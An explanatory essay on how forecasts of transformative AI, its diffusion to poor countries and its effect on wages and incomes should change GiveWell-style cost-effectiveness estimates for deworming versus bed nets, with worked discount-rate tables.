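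In 2022, St. Jules suggested that saving a life could be worth more than GiveWell thinks, because AI might lengthen or improve the lives of those who survive. He would discount life-saving programmes only for the risk of extinction or global catastrophe. He thought there was only a small chance that AI would have saved the same child anyway, since GiveWell mostly funds work that pays off within a couple of years. But in a later discussion, he considered the case where short timelines cut off a programme's effects, so that GiveWell's top charities would add 5 to 10 years of life per child instead of the usual estimate of 50 to 70.

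The two comments describe different outcomes, which affect the choice between nets and deworming differently. The table below uses the same 3.8% yearly chance of arrival, counts each of a saved child's next 60 years equally, and discounts deworming income at GiveWell's 4%.

| What AI does when it arrives | Loss of years for a saved child | Loss of deworming income |
|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone | 60% | 54% |
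| Kills everyone in one case out of ten; otherwise makes the extra income worthless | 6% | 54% |
| Kills everyone in one case out of ten; otherwise changes neither | 6% | 5% |

Fear of extinction is therefore a poor reason to move money from deworming to nets, because extinction would destroy about the same share of both benefits. The case for nets comes from the middle row, where AI goes well enough that people live and extra income no longer matters to them. Donors who are pessimistic about AI and donors who expect abundance might both want to spend quickly, but only those who expect abundance have a strong reason to prefer saving lives to raising incomes.

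The 6% loss would disappear if AI added about four and a half years to the life of everyone who survived its arrival, which would bring the expected number of years saved back to 60. Delaney went further in his reply to St. Jules and wondered whether the best guess for the life expectancy of someone alive today should be over 100 years, or far more if there is even a small chance of a world without death. Including that small chance makes the argument hard to use, because the estimate would then depend almost entirely on a number nobody can check. A 1% chance of living 10,000 years, for example, adds 100 expected years, which is more than an ordinary life. A modest allowance for longer lives is defensible, and it is enough to show that short timelines do not automatically reduce the value of bed nets.

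### Changing the model as well as the rate

A discount rate treats AI as one more thing that might go wrong each year, but AI could change wages, growth, disease and survival all at once. Delaney's companion post, *GiveWell misuses discount rates*, explains that GiveWell multiplies its best guesses together, a method that fails when the inputs move together, as they would if AI changed them all. The method gives the right answer for vitamin A programmes because learning that the price of tablets had doubled would not change our estimates of how well they work or how many children would die without them.

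If AI raised income growth in poor countries, *g*, to 10% a year, the consumption part of GiveWell's discount rate would be 5.9%, with η at 1.59. Adding the other 2.3 points gives a rate of 8.2%, which reduces the value of the deworming example by 55%. If AI instead stopped growth in those countries, the consumption part would fall to zero and deworming would be worth 47% more, provided that treated children still earned the same percentage more than others. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected value is within about 4% of the original estimate. If η is 1, growth doesn't affect the estimate. Raising both the hazard and *g* to allow for an AI boom would count the same boom twice.

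Researchers have done little of this rebuilding so far. Delaney asked in a comment on the Forum summary of *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* why the review ignored his proposal to use a range of rates. The reply was that his points were valid but that the reviewers and GiveWell had agreed to leave the matter out of scope.

Coefficient Giving has since offered money for it. The call for proposals that Mousa announced in June 2026 covers abrupt changes that fall short of catastrophe. Coefficient Giving leaves catastrophes to its fund for Navigating Transformative AI. This scope is almost the reverse of Joshi's table, which counted only extinction among AI outcomes. Coefficient Giving suggests research on new weights for health and income, and on whether funders should leave alone the problems AI may soon help solve faster and concentrate on likely bottlenecks.

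Economists often hold that people will give up more consumption for a given improvement in health as they grow richer, which is an argument for new weights. On that view, the discount rate for health should equal the rate for consumption minus the yearly growth in what people would pay for health. Very fast economic growth could considerably widen the gap between the two rates. But *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* found little agreement on the right rate for health, and the literature it cites doesn't measure how quickly willingness to pay rises.

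Most of the call is about preparing poor countries. Coefficient Giving describes one future in which AI automates so much work that ending poverty quickly becomes technically possible, though nothing guarantees that the poor would share in the gains. In another, factories return to rich countries and AI takes over the call centre and software jobs that poor countries had hoped to attract. Governments that rely on taxing wages would then struggle to pay for health and welfare. The suggested projects include:

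- 12 to 18 months of research on tax systems that could survive a fall in wage income;
- a quarterly survey of pay, hours and employment in outsourcing and similar work;
- a small team inside a government to redesign cash transfers for a disrupted labour market;
- stronger clinical trial and regulatory systems, so that new treatments do not wait years for approval.

For a donor choosing between programmes, this means deworming competes with work whose value depends on AI arriving, as well as with bed nets. Such work is harder to test than deworming, which has one long randomised trial behind it, because nobody can run a trial of tax reform for an economy that does not exist yet. Coefficient Giving says it has no firm thesis about what the strongest proposals will look like. Applications closed on 21 August and grants may last two years, so some results may not come before 2028.

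GiveWell appears to have published no position on how AI timelines should enter its cost-effectiveness models. Its public reply to both Delaney and Joshi was "Thanks for your entry!" Its writing on AI concerns research tools. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes asking AI models to criticise its work in six areas. One criticism it thought worth pursuing was that better housing might explain some of the fall in deaths that researchers credit to bed nets. In the June 2026 webinar, GiveWell staff answered a question about AI by describing a tool that gathers survey data and further use of AI to find flaws in their models.

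Judging by the webinar, an adjustment for AI might also not seem urgent to GiveWell because its estimates are already so uncertain. GiveWell had predicted that a $17 million grant for childhood vaccination in Nigeria would prevent about 4,000 deaths, and now thinks it prevented about 8,000. Cohen called such estimates "pretty noisy". An error of that size is as large as the whole loss to deworming from a 3.8% hazard. But mistakes about costs can make a programme look better or worse than it is, and GiveWell can correct them by checking after a few years. If its hazard is too low, every programme with distant benefits looks too good, and GiveWell can't discover the mistake by reviewing past grants before AI arrives.

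## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

### When transformative AI arrives

A donor who wants a hazard for AI has to rely on forecasters, whose dates in 2026 differ by more than 20 years.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, give some of the earliest dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which roughly means that an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every cognitive task will arrive before 2028. They assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The extra income from deworming would not have started by then, so a donor who accepts this forecast and believes such AI would eliminate the whole benefit should discount deworming's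 value by at least 35% to 65% on that chance alone.

Their main evidence is a report by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists others who changed their forecasts after the report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

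In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's findings, which he had at first largely endorsed, concern the automation of AI research, and that an AI that excels at AI research may still lack the data to master other fields. He also doubts how much AI speeds up the researchers. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated a speed-up of as much as 12 times. Tadepalli calculates that even a speed-up of 7 times would imply that the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its AI models. OpenAI researchers' answers to a similar question from the company imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The objection about other fields matters more for deworming, because its benefits depend on wages in places like rural Kenya.

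The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, reports a much later date. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median year for superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, was 2047.

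These dates are probably too late. The same experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had predicted some of the slowest progress. But people who underestimated progress on programming tasks may still be right that the last few per cent of office work will take decades to automate.

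The philosopher Toby Ord argued in March 2026 that most people should not choose between short and long timelines. Well-informed experts disagree about the dates, and anyone who adopts a narrow range has to assume that they see more clearly than most of their peers. Individual experts' ranges are also wide. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI Futures forecaster known for short timelines, gave 2030 as his median for AI that matches top experts, but his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He uses the term for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the pace of science and technology.

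Forecasts change quickly, which supports Ord. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. One reply to Ord was that people should still plan mainly for early dates, because their work has more influence if AI comes soon. That may be true of AI safety work, but deworming doesn't influence how AI turns out, so its donors can weight each date by its probability.

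Ord uses his argument to defend slow projects. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of coming first, so writing one keeps 80% of its expected value. Deworming takes far longer. By 2038, Ord's median date, a child treated this year would have had only about four years of extra income. If the hazard rate is constant between Ord's dates and, as before, AI wipes out all later income gains at once, deworming loses about 57% of its expected value. With the expert panel's dates, it loses about 36%. The wide range of dates is a good reason not to dismiss deworming, but the discount is still heavy unless AI is slow to reach the recipients or some of their extra income keeps its value.

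### How long the effects take to reach the poorest

A commenter on *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health* pointed out that the post's argument depends on AI benefiting poor people in developing countries, and that neither industrialisation nor computing had benefited everyone equally. Someone replied that the Industrial Revolution had probably done more to lift people in those countries out of poverty than any known health programme, and offered to bet on it. The commenter agreed that it had very likely reduced poverty overall, but thought it had taken a long time. The commenter wanted to see social or legal changes that would quickly bring AI's gains to the people a development programme serves before expecting AI to undermine that programme within a few decades.

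Both sides can be right, because a technology can do more against poverty than any charity and still come too late to affect income due in the 2040s. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) reports that even in the first industrial countries, wages rose only a lifetime after the Industrial Revolution began. If AI took that long to raise wages, people would still gain nearly all the extra income expected from deworming.

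More recent technologies have spread much faster. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. Countries differed in adoption lag, the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, and in how intensively they used the technology once it arrived. The average lag was 42 years, but it fell from 130 years for mechanical spindles to 14 for mobile phones and 6 for the internet.

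A deworming model should not use the 42-year average lag unadjusted, because that average includes rich countries and counts from the date of invention. A donor needs to know how far poor countries trail the leaders. A better guide to this is the gap between countries near the fast end of the range (10th percentile) and those near the slow end (90th). For electricity the lags were 16 and 71 years, a gap of 55. For mobile phones they were 11 and 19, and for the internet 3 and 9. If AI spreads like mobile phones or the internet, it will reach slow countries six to eight years after fast ones.

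Countries have diverged, however, in how intensively they use technologies. On average, non-Western countries use a technology about 47% as intensively as Western ones, and the gap is wider for newer technologies than for those of 200 years ago. Comin and Mestieri find that late arrival explains much of the divergence in countries' incomes in the nineteenth century, while low intensity of use explains the divergence in the twentieth. This suggests that AI will reach non-Western countries early but be used lightly there for decades.

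Figures on AI use fit that pattern so far. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. The estimates are based on Microsoft's own usage data, adjusted for things like internet access. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports Microsoft's second-quarter figures as 28.8% and 16.2%.

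The gap in AI use between the Global North and South is widening in percentage points, as it did in the second half of 2025, when Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) found that it grew from 9.8 to 10.6 points. But use in the South was about 56% of use in the North in both quarters of 2026, so the South is keeping up proportionally. The South's average also hides lower use in the places that matter most here. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* puts use below 10% in some of the least developed countries in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, and estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity and an internet connection. Use in Malawi and Laos is low even for their income and internet access, apparently because AI models work poorly in their languages.

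None of this measures economic change. Someone who asked a chatbot one question counts as a user, even if their job hasn't changed. AI can also affect people who never use it, for instance if foreign companies stop buying their country's exports. *AI Diffusion to Low- and Middle Income Countries* (2024) identifies international supply chains as a main route by which new technology spreads, so the countries that trade most would probably see both AI adoption and any loss of exports sooner.

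In the earlier example, a 5% annual hazard with no delay cuts the programme's present value from $15.04 to $5.45, a loss of 64%. If AI takes 15 years after its arrival to affect the recipients, all the income up to year 15 is safe, and the multiplier for each later year *t* is 0.95^(*t* − 15) instead of 0.95^*t*. The present value is then $10.65, a loss of 29%. The table repeats the calculation for Ord's dates and the expert panel's, and for an eight-year delay like that of mobile phones.

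| Delay before AI affects recipients | Loss at a steady 5% hazard | Loss on Ord's dates | Loss on the expert panel's dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 57% | 36% |
| 8 years | 45% | 41% | 23% |
| 15 years | 29% | 27% | 14% |

Even a donor who is certain that transformative AI will arrive in 2027 should count about a third of deworming's value if the delay is 15 years, and about 5% if it is eight years.

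A fixed delay is a simplification. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* instead models each country as closing a constant fraction of its remaining gap with the leaders every year, with the fraction depending on factors such as trade and workers' skills. If the fraction were 5%, half the gap would close in about 14 years, and the value of the extra income would fade over decades instead of stopping all at once.

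The evidence for some delay is good, but it is weaker for a delay as long as 15 years, since phones and the internet reached slow-adopting countries less than 15 years after fast-adopting ones. All 25 technologies in Comin and Mestieri's data also needed people to install, repair and run them. AI that could do much of this work itself might spread faster than any of them.

### What a healthier or better-schooled adult gains

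Once AI has reached the recipients, the remaining benefit depends on how much of their income still comes from work and how much more a healthier worker earns. GiveWell expects deworming to raise income by about 1.4%. For a household that gets all its income from work, a 1.4% rise in pay raises income by the same amount. If three-quarters of its income comes from elsewhere, such as government payments funded by an AI boom, the same rise in pay adds only 0.35%, which is 25% of the original benefit. If AI instead doubles the pay advantage of healthier workers, a household living entirely on wages gains 2.8%, or 200% of the original benefit. Both percentages are before any allowance for people being richer.

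Job losses from AI would justify a steep discount on health and schooling only if paid work disappeared completely, or if the gains from AI were shared so that other income replaced wages. People who expect AI to replace workers often assume one or the other when they conclude that health and schooling will stop paying. But AI could also push wages down without anyone compensating the workers, as in some of Coefficient Giving's scenarios. If a worker's pay halved and health still raised it by 1.4%, the raise would be worth as much as before with η at 1, and about 1.5 times as much with η at 1.59, because the worker would be poorer.

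The forecasts in this section mostly concern desk work. Many people in the places that receive deworming are farmers or manual labourers, and machines may take longer to replace them. If so, the return to schooling would fall before the return to physical strength. It is hard to say which of these deworming relies on, since GiveWell's prior estimate allows for effects on both health and learning, but schooling programmes would be more exposed to an early fall in the return to schooling.

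AI could also raise the return to schooling. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak skills among the things that keep developing countries from using AI to raise productivity, along with poor electricity, connectivity, data, management and institutions. It recommends "small AI", cheap tools for particular tasks that countries adapt to local languages and needs. If skilled users are scarce, they should be able to earn more, but this is an inference from what limits adoption, and it holds only as long as AI needs a competent person to use it.

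A trial in Ghana shows how quickly AI might change the supply of skills. In a comment on his own post, Häberli relays results for Rori, an AI mathematics tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp. Rising Academies, a school network, tested it in 2023 with 637 pupils aged 8 to 14, and the treatment group used it during study hall. After eight months, a quarter of the pupils had dropped out of the data because they attended school irregularly. Among the rest, scores on a 35-question test rose by 5.13 points with the tutor and 2.12 points without it, a difference of roughly an extra year of learning.

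This is a large effect on mathematics scores, but it applies only to pupils who came to school regularly. For a donor, cheap tutoring could make education charities much more cost-effective today. But if any child can soon gain a year of learning for very little money, an employer has less reason to pay extra for someone who gained that year through a programme in 2026. A commenter objected that tutoring chatbots are very different from the AGI that most safety researchers worry about. The objection is fair here, since we can infer little from a tool that helps a child learn arithmetic about wages after machines can do most office work.

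This point has the least evidence of the four. Generative AI has been in wide use for only about four years, so no researcher has followed children who grew up with it through their working lives. A retained share of one half is a guess, though a more reasonable one than zero. With a 15-year delay and a 5% hazard, that share reduces the loss from 29% to about 15%.

### How much extra income matters to people who have become richer

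Suppose that AI raises a Kenyan worker's income from $1,000 a year to $10,000. How much a small raise from deworming would still matter depends on the value of η and on whether the raise grows along with the worker's income.

With utility curvature η, the value of an extra dollar to someone who consumes *c* dollars a year is proportional to *c*^(−η). If η is 1 and consumption rises from $1,000 to $10,000 a year, each extra dollar does a tenth as much good. But a 1.4% raise is then $140 instead of $14, so its value is unchanged. In general, the value of a given percentage gain is proportional to *c*^(1 − η). If η is 1.59, a tenfold rise in consumption multiplies that value by 10^(−0.59), or about 0.26.

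The raise from better health grows with income if the boom increases wages. But if the worker's wage stays at $1,000 and the government provides the other $9,000, better health still adds only $14. That $14 is worth a tenth of what it would be without the boom if η is 1, and less than 3% if η is 1.59.

| How income rises | Value kept at η = 1 | Value kept at η = 1.59 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages double | 100% | 66% |
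| Payments double income, wages stay the same | 50% | 33% |
| Wages rise tenfold | 100% | 26% |
| Payments raise income tenfold, wages stay the same | 10% | 3% |

GiveWell counts percentage gains, and *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* found that it uses both values of η. A wage boom would therefore leave the value of deworming unchanged under one of GiveWell's assumptions, but reduce its post-boom value by three-quarters under the other.

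A good argument against using 1 for such large changes is that it implies a 1.4% raise does a billionaire as much good as it does a farmer. Someone who doubts this could still accept 1 as an approximation for the range of incomes in the Kenyan trial, but want a higher figure for people who have become ten times richer.

Even at 1.59, part of the discount is already in GiveWell's model. The commenter who doubted that AI's gains would spread quickly also suspected that evaluators had already assumed substantial ordinary growth, so a boom 30 years away might change their models only modestly. GiveWell's 3% growth rate would make people 2.4 times richer by 2056 without AI. If AI makes them ten times richer than today by then, they will be about four times richer than GiveWell expects, and a given percentage gain that year will be worth 43% of what it is worth in the current model.

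Growth therefore justifies a steep discount only if η is above 1 or the added income doesn't come through wages. Suppose again that the hazard is 5%, and that AI makes the recipients ten times richer than they would otherwise have been as soon as it reaches them. If the added income comes through wages, deworming loses none of its value when η is 1. When η is 1.59, it loses 47% with no delay and 22% with a 15-year delay. If the money comes as payments and wages don't rise, the losses when η is 1 are 57% with no delay and 26% with a 15-year delay, nearly as large as if AI had eliminated the extra income from deworming.
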